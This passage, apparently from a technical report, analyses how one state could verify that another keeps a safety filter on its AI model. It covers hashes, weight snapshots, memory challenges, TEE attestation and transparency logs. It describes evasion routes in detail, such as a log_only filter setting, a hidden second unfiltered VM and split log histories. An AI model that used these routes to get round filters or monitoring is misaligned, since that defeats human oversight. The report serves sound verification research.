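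Suppose A had left the serving settings out of its manifest, and that the file contained this line:

```
filter_mode = log_only
```

In this mode the gateway sends every request to the filter and records the verdict, but passes the request to the model regardless, so the filter blocks nothing. The root still matches because the gateway, filter, threshold and routing rules are all the approved versions, and the daily log looks normal. B has verified every file on the list and has still been cheated, because the list omits the setting that turns this mode on.

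IBM's command for verifying a Granite model also has exclusions. It skips the `.git` folder and the `.gitattributes` file, which hold version-control data. That seems harmless, because the model doesn't use them when it runs. But if A is allowed to write the exclusions, B should read them as carefully as the manifest.

Besides files, a program may read settings from the command that starts it, from the operating system or from a server elsewhere on the network. Both sides have read the gateway's code, so they can list everything it takes in. They could then build the gateway so that it won't start if it finds a setting that isn't in the manifest. B has no such list for A's secret inference code, which is another reason to have the gateway, rather than the model's own software, block requests.

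The boundary should include everything that can affect the promise and exclude whatever changes for unrelated reasons. If A included its request logs or the current time, the root would change every second and B would learn nothing from a change. Some things both affect the promise and change for unrelated reasons, such as the batch size, which is how many requests the chips process together. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* lists it among the things a checker must know to reproduce a model's output exactly, along with the type of chip, the weights as A deploys them, how A divides the work among chips, and the software versions. Only the batch size changes during ordinary operation, so A can record it in the log, where it takes up a single integer, and put the other four in the manifest.

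### Identity, not similarity

Because of the avalanche effect, a mismatch gives B no measure of how serious a change is. Consider four things A might do to its model:

- It trains the model a little further so that it stops refusing dangerous requests.
- It fixes a fault that made the model give wrong answers about medicines.
- It quantizes the weights, meaning that it stores each number with fewer bits to save memory.
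- It saves exactly the same numbers in a different order.

All four give a new hash, though only the first is clearly harmful and the last has no effect on what the model does. Quantization is the most extreme case. If A stored each weight in two bytes, its 1 TB would hold 500 billion weights. Storing each weight in one byte instead would leave a 500 GB file with 31,250 pieces. Probably none of them would match any of the old pieces, though the model might behave almost as before.

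It would be risky for B to use a fingerprint that changes only a little when the file changes a little, because a small change can have a large effect. For example, raising a threshold from 0.50 to 0.99 alters only two characters. An adversary could also look for the most harmful change that is still small enough for B to accept.

A and B can remove some of the harmless mismatches by agreeing on procedures. To deal with reordering, they could hash the numbers in a fixed order, whatever the layout of the files. For quantization, A could commit to the original weights and to a conversion program that always gives the same result. A checker with access to both could then run the conversion and confirm the new hash, as with a reproducible build. This works only for changes that follow mechanically from something already approved, so somebody would have to test a retrained filter again as a new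 one.

### Why live memory is harder

Everything in the manifest is a file, but A's chips copy the weights into memory and compute there. B would like to hash that copy because it is the one used to answer requests.

A hash of everything in memory would be useless because there would be no reference value to compare it with. Along with the weights, the chips hold intermediate results and cached data for each conversation, which change constantly as A serves 116 requests a second.

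The weights should stay constant while the model is only answering requests, but they are split across many chips. One copy of A's model needs at least 13 chips with 80 GB of memory each, and more to leave room for conversations. Each chip holds a different part of the weights, called a shard. If A moves from 16 chips to 32, every shard changes even though the model hasn't, so B needs a hash for each shard and a record of how the shards fit together. During training, the weights change at every step, so nobody can write down the right hash in advance.

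### Weight snapshots

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to hash weights during operation, to catch states or companies that break rules on large training runs. The chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it, would briefly freeze the chip at random moments, copy its shard of the weights to storage that the prover controls, and compute the shard's hash. The chip would then either keep the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or sign it and send it to a server that the verifier trusts. In the second case, the chip would resume work only after the server confirmed receipt.

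The snapshots have to be taken at random times because A could otherwise load innocent weights just before each one. The verifier gets only the hash at first. Later it can demand the shard that was hashed, and A can't substitute another one. A must also say which training run produced the shard, and the verifier can check this by repeating part of the run.

Snapshots can be rare. Suppose A has 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and exceeds a limit on training by 115,000 chip-days of work, squeezed into 30 days. About 3,800 chips, or 3.8% of the total, must have taken part. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, the chance that it takes at least one in 30 days is $1-e^{-3}$, or 95%. A chip picked at random therefore holds incriminating evidence with a probability of about $q=0.038\times0.95\approx0.036$. To catch A with probability $p$, B must inspect

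$$s \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-q)}$$

chips. For $p=0.9$ this comes to about 62 every 30 days, close to the 771 a year in Shavit's table. Shavit also estimated that 232 inspectors could catch runs of roughly this size among ten million faster chips worldwide, when the International Atomic Energy Agency had about 280 inspectors. Ten million was then more than five times the world's stock of such chips.

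Snapshots could also help B look for a hidden copy of A's model on a server without a gateway. If that server's chips logged a shard that was not accounted for in any manifest, B could ask about it.

The difficulties are mostly in the firmware. Different programs store weights in different parts of memory, so the firmware needs a way to locate them. It also needs a way to determine when to take a snapshot, since the same chips run climate models and other work that the agreement doesn't cover, and Shavit found no straightforward way to distinguish covered work from the rest. Some chips would have to be exempt, and the guarantee would apply only to those that A lets B monitor. Each snapshot also makes the other chips in a training run wait for the frozen one. Finally, B has to believe that the chip is running the logging firmware.

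Reviewers have since treated the idea as plausible but not ready for use. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rated its feasibility as medium and estimated that it would take one to five years to develop, though they thought it was probably worth attempting on existing chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that weights are hard to identify if the prover has disguised them. The prover might, for example, keep them scrambled in memory and unscramble each part only when the chip needs it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, classed snapshots and related proofs of training as "requires R&D", a category for mechanisms that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes.

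### Timed memory challenges

B could also check A's memory from outside. Since B has its own copy of the common filter, it can pick a piece of the filter's weights, send A a fresh random number $r$, and ask for $H(r\,\|\,\text{piece})$ within a short time limit. The random number stops A from storing only the answer and discarding the piece. A could also keep the approved filter on a disk or another server and fetch it whenever B asks, but this takes longer than reading from the chip's own memory, so an answer after the time limit is suspicious.

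*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind built for GPUs, the chips that run most AI models. The test puts a block of random data in the GPU's memory and sends the GPU challenges at unpredictable times. To answer, the GPU must make many scattered reads from the block, each depending on the one before. If the operator has moved the data to the host computer's memory, these reads must cross a slower link, which adds a delay of roughly the amount of data divided by the speed of the link. For 16 MB on a link that carries 64 GB a second, the delay is a quarter of a millisecond. Ordinary variation in network delay could easily hide that, so B would have to use larger challenges or place its timer close to the chip.

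Monfared and colleagues report that the difference is observable even over a network, but they describe their measurements as heuristic indicators of use, not proofs. They also tried to identify the hardware from tiny rounding differences in its arithmetic, but this reveals only the GPU model, so another GPU of the same model could respond in its place.

This matters in a data center full of identical chips with very fast connections. *A system overview* reports that, to its author's knowledge, nobody has yet shown that a timing probe at any point in the network can distinguish data in one server's memory from data in another's. Researchers also need a general protocol that lets the machine continue most of its normal work, and measurements of response times from different points in the network. Until then, a timely answer is evidence that the filter is nearby, but not that it is in the server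 B asked about.

Even a correct answer would not show what else is in memory. A could store the approved filter without using it and run different software instead. To rule this out, B can have A fill all of its memory with data that B chooses, then ask for the contents of random locations. If A has kept anything else, some of B's data must be missing. A can then reload the approved software on a machine that holds almost nothing else.

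The engineers behind Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* tested the method on servers with Nvidia H200 chips. Sending the data over the network would be slow, so the machine generates it from a short seed. Each location $n$ gets a label computed from earlier labels $L(p_1),\dots,L(p_k)$:

$$L(n) = H(n \,\|\, L(p_1) \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, L(p_k)).$$

A cheater could delete a label to make room and recompute it when asked, so recomputing has to take longer than the time limit. Amodo Design assumes a limit of 1 ms, and its test processor can compute about 40,900 hashes in that time. Its labels for ordinary memory are designed to take at least 65,536 hashes to recompute. That is only 1.6 times as many, so B needs to be sure that A has no faster hardware attached.

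Labels this hard to replace take a lot of computation to produce. In one configuration, the machine had to compute about 2,000 labels for each one it kept, and filling 130 GiB would have taken 61 hours. Splitting the memory into smaller sections sharply reduced the time. Amodo Design now estimates that filling one compute tray of Nvidia's larger GB200 system would take 43 minutes without the disks and about 24 hours with them. The company extrapolated these estimates from smaller tests, and it has already corrected its figures once after leaving out part of the security requirement.

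A would also have to wipe all connected machines at once, or it could move hidden data from one to the next. If this meant stopping its whole service for 43 minutes, A would turn away about 300,000 requests. Network switches also have memory, which Amodo Design hasn't yet worked out how to wipe. On the machines, Amodo Design expects less than 1 GiB to escape wiping, mostly because the wiping program needs somewhere to run. That is about a thousandth of the space A would need to hide a second copy of its model, but enough for a small program that switches the filter off again after the reload.

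## Tying the hash to the machine that is running

A controls the program that does the hashing, so it could answer B's request by hashing a copy of the approved gateway and filter while its servers run a gateway with no filter. B could demand a hash of that program too, but A could fake that hash in the same way.

Timing tests and memory wipes try to catch this from outside the machine, while remote attestation uses a chip inside it. The machine hashes each piece of software before running it, and the chip signs the result with a key that A can't read. B has to trust the chip, but no longer has to trust A's software to report on itself.

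### Remote attestation, step by step

*Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), a post from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, starts with a device that has its own key pair and a certificate in which its maker vouches for the keys. The private key is never supposed to leave the chip.

When a server starts, it runs several programs in turn. A small program in the chip's read-only memory loads the firmware, the firmware loads the bootloader, the bootloader loads the kernel (the core of the operating system), and the kernel loads the applications. In a measured boot, each program hashes the next one before handing over control. It submits the hash, called a measurement, to a special register that no software can overwrite. The hardware then computes

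$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \text{measurement}).$$

The register on A's gateway server would build up like this:

```
R0 = 000...000
R1 = H(R0 || hash of firmware)
R2 = H(R1 || hash of bootloader)
R3 = H(R2 || hash of kernel)
R4 = H(R3 || hash of gateway, filter and settings)
```

The last value depends on every item and their order. Suppose A loads a doctored kernel that submits false measurements for everything after it. The bootloader has already hashed that kernel, so the register holds some wrong value $R_3'$. To reach the approved $R_4$, the kernel would have to find an $x$ such that $H(R_3' \,\|\, x)=R_4$, which is as hard as finding a preimage. A can restart the machine to return the register to zero, but then the bootloader will hash the doctored kernel again.

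Measured boot doesn't prevent A from loading anything. (A related feature, secure boot, refuses software that lacks a valid signature.) It keeps a record and leaves the judgment to B, who asks for the record as follows:

1. B sends the server a fresh random number, called a nonce.
2. The chip puts the nonce, the register and its own firmware version into a report, and signs it.
3. B checks the signature, then follows a chain of certificates from the chip's key up to a root key that the maker publishes.
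4. B checks that the nonce is the one it sent and that the firmware version has no known security holes.
5. B compares the register with the reference value.

Without the nonce, A could start the machine honestly once, save the signed report and send it to B every day for a year. B computes the reference value for $R_4$ in advance from a reproducible build of the gateway and the agreed versions of everything beneath it.

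A could still keep one honest server aside and forward B's nonce to it. The report would be genuine, but it would describe a machine that handles no requests. In the protocol from *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), the attested program generates its own key pair and puts the public key in the report. Users then encrypt their requests with that key, so that only the attested program can read them. This protects A's ordinary users, whose software can require such a key. It doesn't help against A's intelligence service, which would willingly use another server.

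### Keeping A out of its own server

A report describes what the machine loaded, but A might change the software afterwards. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent this. On an ordinary cloud server, a program called the hypervisor runs the customers' virtual machines and can read all their memory. In a TEE, the processor encrypts the memory with a key that no software can reach, so the hypervisor can read only encrypted data. Early versions, such as Intel's SGX, protected a single program and had little memory. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine, so companies can run ordinary software with few changes.

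The industry calls this confidential computing and sells it to customers who don't want the cloud company running their programs to see their data. A and B would instead use it to keep A out of a program that A itself runs on its own machines, as B wants.

GPUs have their own memory, so they need their own protection. NVIDIA's H100 has a confidential mode with its own key and report, and it encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPU. Intel's documentation describes a combined check: Intel's service verifies the processor's report and sends the GPU's report to NVIDIA's service. A verifier using this check would have to trust two American companies to run their online services honestly. Model size has been another obstacle. Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that confidential computing didn't support several GPUs working together. Intel's documentation now covers attesting several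 GPUs in a batch, but *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) still lists the size of frontier models as a difficulty, because they don't fit in a single TEE.

For the promise about the filter, A could put the gateway, the common filter, the threshold and the routing rules in one small protected virtual machine. But B also needs to know that the model accepts requests only from this gateway, so the servers that run the model need their own attested program that rejects any request without the gateway's signature.

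Even with TEEs, B has to worry about what isn't measured. Gloria Z points to the security firm Trail of Bits' audit of WhatsApp's private AI service, which stressed settings that affect the program but aren't measured, such as environment variables. The line `filter_mode = log_only` would be one such setting. An attacker who takes over the kernel after startup could also change files without changing the register. Gloria Z therefore recommends a stripped-down system with no command shell or package manager, which leaves an intruder fewer tools.

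A larger gap, in Gloria Z's view, is that an attested virtual machine can't detect others on the same hardware. A could start a second one there, with the same model and no filter, and every report from the first would still be correct. Gloria Z's example is a data center with 10,000 GPUs that secretly diverts 1% of its capacity. If each GPU does $10^{15}$ operations a second, the diverted share does $10^{24}$ operations in under four months, enough to reach the strict training threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A would need much less than this to break its promise. The diverted 100 GPUs could serve six unfiltered copies of its model at 16 GPUs each. B therefore needs an account of everything the chips do, not just a report on one virtual machine.

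### A filter that attests to each answer

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built something close to what A and B need. They were concerned with developers who advertise a safety filter (a "guardrail") and then skip it. Their system puts a public wrapper program, which contains the filter, inside a TEE on Amazon's cloud. The developer's private agent loads afterwards, and the wrapper handles everything that goes in or out. For each input $x$ and response $r$, the TEE signs a report with two values:

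$$m = \text{hash of the wrapper}, \qquad d = H(x, r).$$

A user compares $m$ with the hash of the public code and recomputes $d$ from the conversation. If both match, the user can tell, without seeing the agent, that the response came through the declared filter. When the researchers simulated cheating, the check caught all 10 attempts to alter the filter's code, all 100 changes to a byte of the report and all 100 changes to the response.

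The TEE slowed the filter and the agent by 25% to 38%. Producing a report took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. The server cost 19 cents an hour instead of 1 cent, mainly because everything has to be kept in memory. At A's 116 requests a second, producing a report for each answer would fully occupy at least 12 such machines. A could instead collect a minute's worth of records, about 7,000, in a Merkle tree and have the chip sign the root.

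However, the filter model ran outside the TEE. In the content-safety test, the wrapper sent each text to Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, through another company's online service. The report therefore proves that the wrapper requested a classification, but the user has to trust that service to run the right model. A and B would need the filter's weights inside the TEE, so the Jin figures are a low estimate of their overhead. The filter also caught only 54% of the unsafe texts, and Jin and colleagues insist that nobody should advertise their proof as a proof of safety.

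They also warn that the private agent must not be able to run commands inside the TEE, because it could then bypass the filter. They suggest restricting the agent to text that the machine can't execute. The same rule should apply to A's private policy file. If the policy is a list of patterns, the common gateway can read it safely, but if it can contain code, B has to assume that the code switches off $F$.

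### Secret tests on a secret model

B wants to test A's filter or model with questions that A hasn't seen, and A doesn't want to hand over the weights. The protocol in *Attestable Audits* puts both the weights and the questions in a TEE. A and B each check the TEE's report, then send in their data encrypted. The TEE runs the test and publishes only the final score and a signed statement tying it to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. When someone later uses the model, a TEE loads it only if its hash matches the tested model's, and each answer comes with a link to the score.

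Quantization changes every hash, so in an optional step the TEE takes in the full model, quantizes it and signs a statement linking the hash of the quantized model to the hash of the original. Before, A and B had no good way to establish this link without giving a checker access to A's weights.

Schnabl and colleagues tested the protocol on Amazon's cloud with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Their TEE ran on ordinary processors, not GPUs, and produced 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) a second, compared with 202 on a GPU without a TEE. At those speeds, a 600-token answer would take more than five minutes instead of three seconds. Their introduction gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this appears to be the figure for a processor without the TEE. In the paper's price table, 100,000 tokens cost \$5.80 in the TEE, \$2.61 on the unprotected processor and \$0.12 on the GPU, so the TEE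 cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of this 48-fold difference comes from using processors for work that suits GPUs. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version on GPUs with confidential computing could cost as little as five times the normal price, but they haven't measured it.

This overhead could be acceptable for occasional tests, but A probably couldn't serve 10 million requests a day this way. For now, linking each answer to a test score looks less practical than running the test.

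### Lucid Computing's reports

The start-up Lucid Computing is trying to sell attestation for AI. It closed a \$13 million funding round on November 4, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026). Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* describes software that runs in a TEE, checks whether a particular model is running or whether the operator is training one, and gives outsiders only a yes-or-no answer.

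A yes-or-no answer is attractive because it can leak so little. If B received one every hour, it would get 8,760 bits in a year, or about a kilobyte, from a system with 1 TB of weights. But B cannot check a bare "yes". Lucid Computing's technical guide, *Independent Attestation Verification*, describes how a customer can instead download the signed report with its nonce, certificates and measurements, and check them against the root certificates of AMD, Intel and NVIDIA without going through Lucid.

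The customer then compares the measurements with a list that Lucid publishes, though B would want to compute the list itself. The guide also says that attestation is only a snapshot and doesn't show whether the software does what its supplier claims. Lucid Computing's *Confidential Computing & TEEs* overstates the benefits, which it says include proof that safety checks are active. A fairer claim would be that the machine had loaded the checks when it signed the report.

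*Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes Lucid Computing's attempt to have its own system broken, which may be Lucid's most useful work for A and B. The test uses two servers with eight H100s each, inside a government-funded research institute. It covers where the chips are, how the operator uses them and what model they have loaded. In addition to TEEs, the design uses a separate board that starts before the server, checks the server's firmware and signs measurements of its power use. Special network hardware restricts and records traffic, and another device compares all of this evidence with the jobs the operator declared.

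The institute will plan the attacks without showing Lucid the plan, and the parties have agreed to publish the results even if they are bad. One target is to estimate computation from power use with an error of at most 10%. That would expose a large hidden workload, but A could still hide the work of 1% of its chips within the error. The project is due to take 18 months. Lucid says that sixteen GPUs are not a frontier cluster and that this is "not a treaty-grade verification stack".

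### Hardware that can refuse

At best, an attestation lets B detect a violation after A has loaded the wrong software. Some researchers want hardware that stops the violation. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe one such design, flexHEG, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the first part of a three-part study for ARIA, a British government research agency. The design pairs each AI chip with a smaller chip, called a guarantee processor, and seals both in a tamper-resistant enclosure. The guarantee processor monitors the instructions and data that enter and leave the AI chip, and can block them because it sits in the data path.

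In A's case, the guarantee processor could reject any request without the gateway's signature. A second virtual machine would not help A then, because its requests would reach the same AI chip by the same path. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider building the mechanism into new chips, adding it to existing ones, and repurposing the controller that connects a chip to the network.

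Nobody has published how much the guarantee processor would reduce a chip's performance. Ansari calls this an open engineering question, because all of the chip's communication would have to pass through that processor. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to get them into enough data centers. By then A may have many older chips without them.

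### The root of trust

Every method so far ends in a signature, and B has to decide whether to trust the chip that made it. Gloria Z thinks this is the hardest problem. Anyone who holds a chip's key, or can certify a new key, can sign a report for any software without owning the chip. If the maker is in A's country, A's government might order it to certify a false key, and the chain of certificates would still look valid to B. If the maker is in B's country, A may fear that the chip contains a back door. Gloria Z concludes that relying only on makers from one country is probably unacceptable.

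The owner is also a threat. Researchers with physical access to the machines have defeated commercial TEEs, and Intel and AMD have said that they don't design these products to resist such attacks. This is reasonable for cloud computing, where the main worry is a dishonest employee and the company has locked cages and cameras. But A would own the cages and cameras, and could work on a server in private for months. Schnabl and colleagues count memory encryption as a defense against physical attackers. Gloria Z thinks a state could get past it fairly easily, which seems the safer assumption for a treaty.

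In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by its physical quirks instead of a stored key, which an owner might extract. They re-identified individual GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small tests, whereas the rounding differences that Monfared and colleagues used distinguished only one GPU model from another. A fingerprint would help B notice a substituted chip, but it wouldn't establish what software the chip is running.

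Another response is to use chips from two makers. Schnabl and colleagues point out that every step could run on several kinds of TEE, with each party choosing which report to believe. But a single broken TEE would leak the secrets. Suppose each of two kinds has a 10% chance of being compromised, independently of the other. The chance that both reports are false is then 1%, but the chance that at least one TEE leaks is 19%. The method therefore suits A's model weights poorly and is better for the common filter, which both sides already know, although A would still have to make sure that B's chip couldn't record requests from A's users.

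Ansari argues that hardware should have to reveal tampering, as in nuclear safeguards, rather than be impossible to tamper with. If A can't open an enclosure and close it again without leaving a trace, inspectors can detect that it was opened. This standard is easier to meet, but it doesn't address faults that were in the chip when it left the factory.

### Warhead inspections

Nuclear arms control has faced a version of this problem for decades. An inspector wants to confirm that an object is a real warhead before its owner dismantles it. A radiation detector can help, but its full reading would reveal design secrets. American laboratories therefore developed information barriers, which analyze the reading out of sight and show the inspector a result as simple as a red or green light. CIVET, from Brookhaven National Laboratory, used a detailed gamma-ray spectrum and a computer without permanent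 memory, so that no secrets would remain in it afterward. TRIS, from Sandia National Laboratories, compared a coarser reading with a stored template from a known item.

The owner worries that the device might record the secret reading, and the inspector worries that it might show green for a fake. Whoever builds it could hide a function that serves their own side. Engineers have responded by using simple electronics and open designs, and by making spare copies so that one side can randomly pick some to use and others to take apart. These measures make cheating harder, but after decades of work there is still no accepted method for proving that an electronic system is free of vulnerabilities.

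This is discouraging for AI, since a warhead detector does one small task and an H100 has 80 billion transistors. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers it infeasible to verify the whole structure of a finished cutting-edge chip. Methods may exist, but they would destroy the chip. Testing only a sample would still destroy many chips. If A has 10,000 chips and has doctored the 16 that it needs to run one copy of its model, B would have to destroy about 1,340 of them for a 90% chance of picking at least one doctored chip, and the examiner would still have to spot the alteration.

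Inspecting buildings and cables is much easier. The Oxford team points out that inspectors visited missile sites under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, and that nuclear inspections have used shrouds, weighing and outside measurements to limit what visitors learn. A visitor to a data center would mostly see the layout, racks and wiring, which are what B wants to check. Inspectors couldn't inspect millions of chips often, but they could examine each data center once, install monitoring, and return for repairs and random checks.

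### Better hardware, or none in common

In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple think the answer is to build trustworthy hardware. Both worked on the flexHEG study, so they are arguing for their own design. They propose a three-year public program, costing about \$30 million, to produce a working prototype and an open standard. The chip's enclosure would wipe its secrets and disable the chip if it detected tampering. They want the whole design made public so that independent researchers can look for back doors.

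Open chip designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra already exist, and Gloria Z notes that some open designs have reached commercial products, including Chromebooks. B could study such a design line by line, much as it studies the gateway's source code. But a chip has no equivalent of a reproducible build. B can't manufacture the chip again and compare hashes, so it would still have to find out whether the factory followed the design.

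The Oxford team is more doubtful about adding new mechanisms to AI chips. It sees problems of engineering, politics and timing that have "no obvious solution". It prefers to put the new hardware elsewhere, such as in network equipment that cryptographically commits to all the traffic passing through. These devices don't need the most advanced chips, so the two sides could make them together in an older factory. The team thinks focused work might produce them in as little as several months, but admits that the cost and difficulty of using them at scale are unknown. Both sides would also build and guard a neutral data center, where programs could examine the committed data without showing it to either side. This could run alongside confidential computing on existing chips, giving B evidence from two separate roots of trust.

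For A and B, the Oxford approach looks more promising. Their commitment concerns requests passing through a gateway, a point in the network that a simple device can watch. Simple devices are also cheap enough to destroy. If A needs 20 of them, the two states could build 200 and let B choose 180 at random to cut open. A single doctored device would then have a 90% chance of being among those opened. B would still depend on inspectors to ensure that no cable bypassed the 20 devices in use.

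An alternative to chips that both sides trust is to record what the data center sends and receives and rerun samples of the work on separate machines, as *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes. Keys and seals on the chips then become an extra layer of defense. The design still depends on the security of some small devices that do the hashing, compare results and control what information gets out. Because these devices do far less than an AI chip, the two sides have a better chance of understanding everything in them.

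## Keeping the hashes in a ledger

Even if B trusts the small device that hashes A's gateway and signs the result, each signed hash describes only one moment. If B asks in June what A was running on 14 March, A could hand over the good reports and leave out the unfavourable ones, or produce a log of requests written after the fact. A ledger makes this harder by fixing the order of the entries and exposing later changes. With additional mechanisms, it can also let B check that everyone else sees the same history.

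### Chains and trees

The simplest ledger is a hash chain, in which A hashes each new entry $e_i$ together with the hash before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i).$$

A measured boot builds up its register in the same way. Suppose A adds one entry a day from 1 January, containing the roots of its manifest and that day's request log, and B saves only $h_{90}$, which is 32 bytes, on 31 March. The entry for 14 March is number 73, and A can't alter, drop or move it without changing $h_{90}$ unless it finds a collision.

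To check an old entry, B recomputes every link from that entry to the end. For number 73 that means only 18 entries. But if A chained individual requests, checking one from early on 14 March would require B to process about 180 million entries, or nearly 6 GB even if each entry were only a hash. A transparency log avoids this by keeping all the records in one Merkle tree that grows at its right-hand edge. The operator periodically signs a tree head, which gives the number of records and the tree's root hash.

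Engineers developed these logs for website certificates. When a browser connects to a bank, it relies on a certification authority to confirm that the key it receives belongs to the bank, but a careless or corrupt authority can certify an impostor's key. Under Certificate Transparency, authorities submit their certificates to public logs, and the log's operator returns a signed promise to add each one within a fixed delay. Browsers can refuse certificates without this promise, so an authority that wants its certificates to work has to publish them where the bank can see them. Laurie and colleagues calculate that, if the operator is honest, a false certificate could be in use for at most twice the delay without appearing in the log.

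An inclusion proof shows that one record is in the tree. Readers also need to know that today's tree contains all of yesterday's records unchanged, and for this the operator supplies a consistency proof. Take the seven-record tree again, and suppose B saved the root when the tree held only d0, d1 and d2. The operator hands over four hashes: c and d, which cover d2 and d3, g, which covers d0 and d1, and l, which covers d4 to d6. B computes:

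```
old root = H(g || c)

h        = H(c || d)
k        = H(g || h)
new root = H(k || l)
```

If the old root matches the one B saved and the new root matches the new tree head, the first three records haven't changed, because both roots were computed from the same g and c. A proof for $n$ records needs at most $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil+1$ hashes. After a year A's log would hold 3.65 billion requests, and B could use 33 hashes, or about a kilobyte, to check that it still contained everything from the day before.

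The log preserves only hashes, so someone must also keep the records. If A loses the file for 14 March in a disk failure, or claims to have, B has the root hash but no records to check against it. Laurie and colleagues advise treating a log as misbehaving if its entries stay unavailable for a long time, and A and B could adopt the same rule. At 4 KB a record, a year of A's requests would take about 15 TB, so A could hardly claim that storage was too expensive.

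### Showing different histories to different readers

As long as B saves each tree head and demands a consistency proof for the next, A has to show B a single history. But A could show somebody else another one. Suppose the servers that run A's model accept requests only from a gateway whose hash appears in the log. A builds a gateway with no filter, gives the servers a tree that lists it, and gives B a tree that doesn't:

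```
shown to B:            size 41,207   root 7d20c9e1...   signed by A
shown to the servers:  size 41,207   root e95b3f08...   signed by A
```

Every inclusion and consistency proof verifies in both versions of the log. The two tree heads together prove that A cheated, because A signed both and a tree has only one root at a given size. But somebody has to compare them, and A controls the servers and the network around them.

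Laurie and colleagues leave this problem open. They mention "gossip", in which readers compare the tree heads they have received, but don't define how to do it, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Companies with power over the logs partly address the problem with rules. Apple, for instance, accepts a certificate log on its devices only if the log doesn't show conflicting trees to different parties. Such a rule gives the log's operator a reason to comply, but someone still has to detect violations.

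Newer logs use witnesses, which are independent parties that each remember the last tree head they signed. When the operator sends a new tree head, a witness requires a consistency proof between the two and adds its signature only if the proof is valid. *tlog cosignature*, a specification for these signatures, has readers check that a quorum of witnesses has signed a tree head before relying on any inclusion proof. According to the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, readers of these logs also check the inclusion proof itself, whereas Certificate Transparency lets browsers accept the operator's promise to include the entry.

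The quorum works because an honest witness never signs two conflicting histories. With $n$ witnesses and a quorum of $q$, any two quorums share at least $2q-n$ members. If A and B agree on ten witnesses and require seven signatures, any two quorums share at least four, so A would have to corrupt at least four witnesses to maintain two histories. A would also have to maintain both indefinitely, because no honest witness that had signed one would accept the other.

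This fails if the readers rely on different witnesses. If A's servers required signatures from seven institutes in A's country, and B relied only on its own witnesses, A could give each group a separate tree and nobody would notice. So B should be one of the witnesses, and the servers should reject any tree head that B hasn't signed. The list of required witnesses belongs in the manifest, since A could otherwise remove this protection by editing the list.

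A-SIT, an Austrian information-security center, also lists anonymous communication among the defenses. An operator who can't tell who is asking doesn't know which version to show. Anonymity should work better for a public log with millions of readers than for a treaty log with two, where A could guess who was asking.

### Who should keep the log?

A could keep its own log. The risk is limited because B holds A's signed tree heads, so A can't rewrite anything they cover. A neutral body could keep the log instead, which would help if A and B later disagreed about whether A had delivered an entry on time. But that body could be hacked or pressured, and its log would be of little use if it went offline during a crisis. Laurie and colleagues suggest that websites present promises from several logs, so that an authority can't cheat by colluding with one operator. Similarly, A and B could each keep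 a full log and require A's servers to check both.

In a co-signed log, a tree head is valid only when every party has signed it. With two parties, this is the witness scheme with a quorum of two, and neither can later deny the history. But B can refuse to sign. If A's servers won't accept new software without B's signature, this again gives B a veto over security patches. A and B should agree that a signature means only "I have seen this tree head and it extends the last one", not "I approve of what is in it". They could also let neutral witnesses sign in B's place if B doesn't respond within, say, 48 hours.

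A blockchain is a ledger that many computers, or nodes, keep jointly. Each new block of entries contains the hash of the block before, as in a hash chain, and the nodes follow a rule to agree on which block comes next. In Bitcoin, anyone can run nodes under any number of names, so a vote by name would let one person vote many times. Influence depends on computing power instead, and rewriting an old block would mean outcomputing everybody else. Bitcoin needs this because its users are strangers who might spend the same coin twice, so the nodes have to agree on which payment came first.

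A and B don't have this problem, because they know each other and the order of their entries doesn't affect either promise. If they ran a private blockchain with 50 nodes each, each would control its own nodes, so there would still be only two independent votes. The usual protocols for agreement among known nodes need $3f+1$ independent nodes to tolerate $f$ dishonest ones. To tolerate one cheat, A and B would therefore need two more independent states that they both trust, and finding them is a diplomatic problem that software doesn't solve. For a small group of known parties, consensus among many nodes seems to add complexity to a co-signed log with little benefit.

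A public blockchain can still help as a notice board. If A and B put each day's 32-byte tree head on the Bitcoin blockchain, a third country could later confirm roughly when it appeared and that neither had changed it since. Publishing the tree head in a few newspapers would do much the same.

Any of these ledgers may have to outlast its cryptography. Under Certificate Transparency, an operator can't change a log's hash function. If the function begins to look weak, the operator has to freeze the log and start a new one. A and B would need to do this early, rehashing all the old records with the new function while the old one was still secure. Once the old function was broken, a party that could find collisions might have two versions of a record that matched the same old hash, and could choose which one to rehash.

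### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple runs the closest large-scale system to this design. Some AI features on its phones and computers need models too large for the device, so the device sends the request to Private Cloud Compute (PCC), a service Apple launched in 2024. The server has to decrypt the request to answer it. Apple promises that it doesn't keep the data and that its staff can't see it. Users normally have no way to check such a promise.

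Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how a public log helps:

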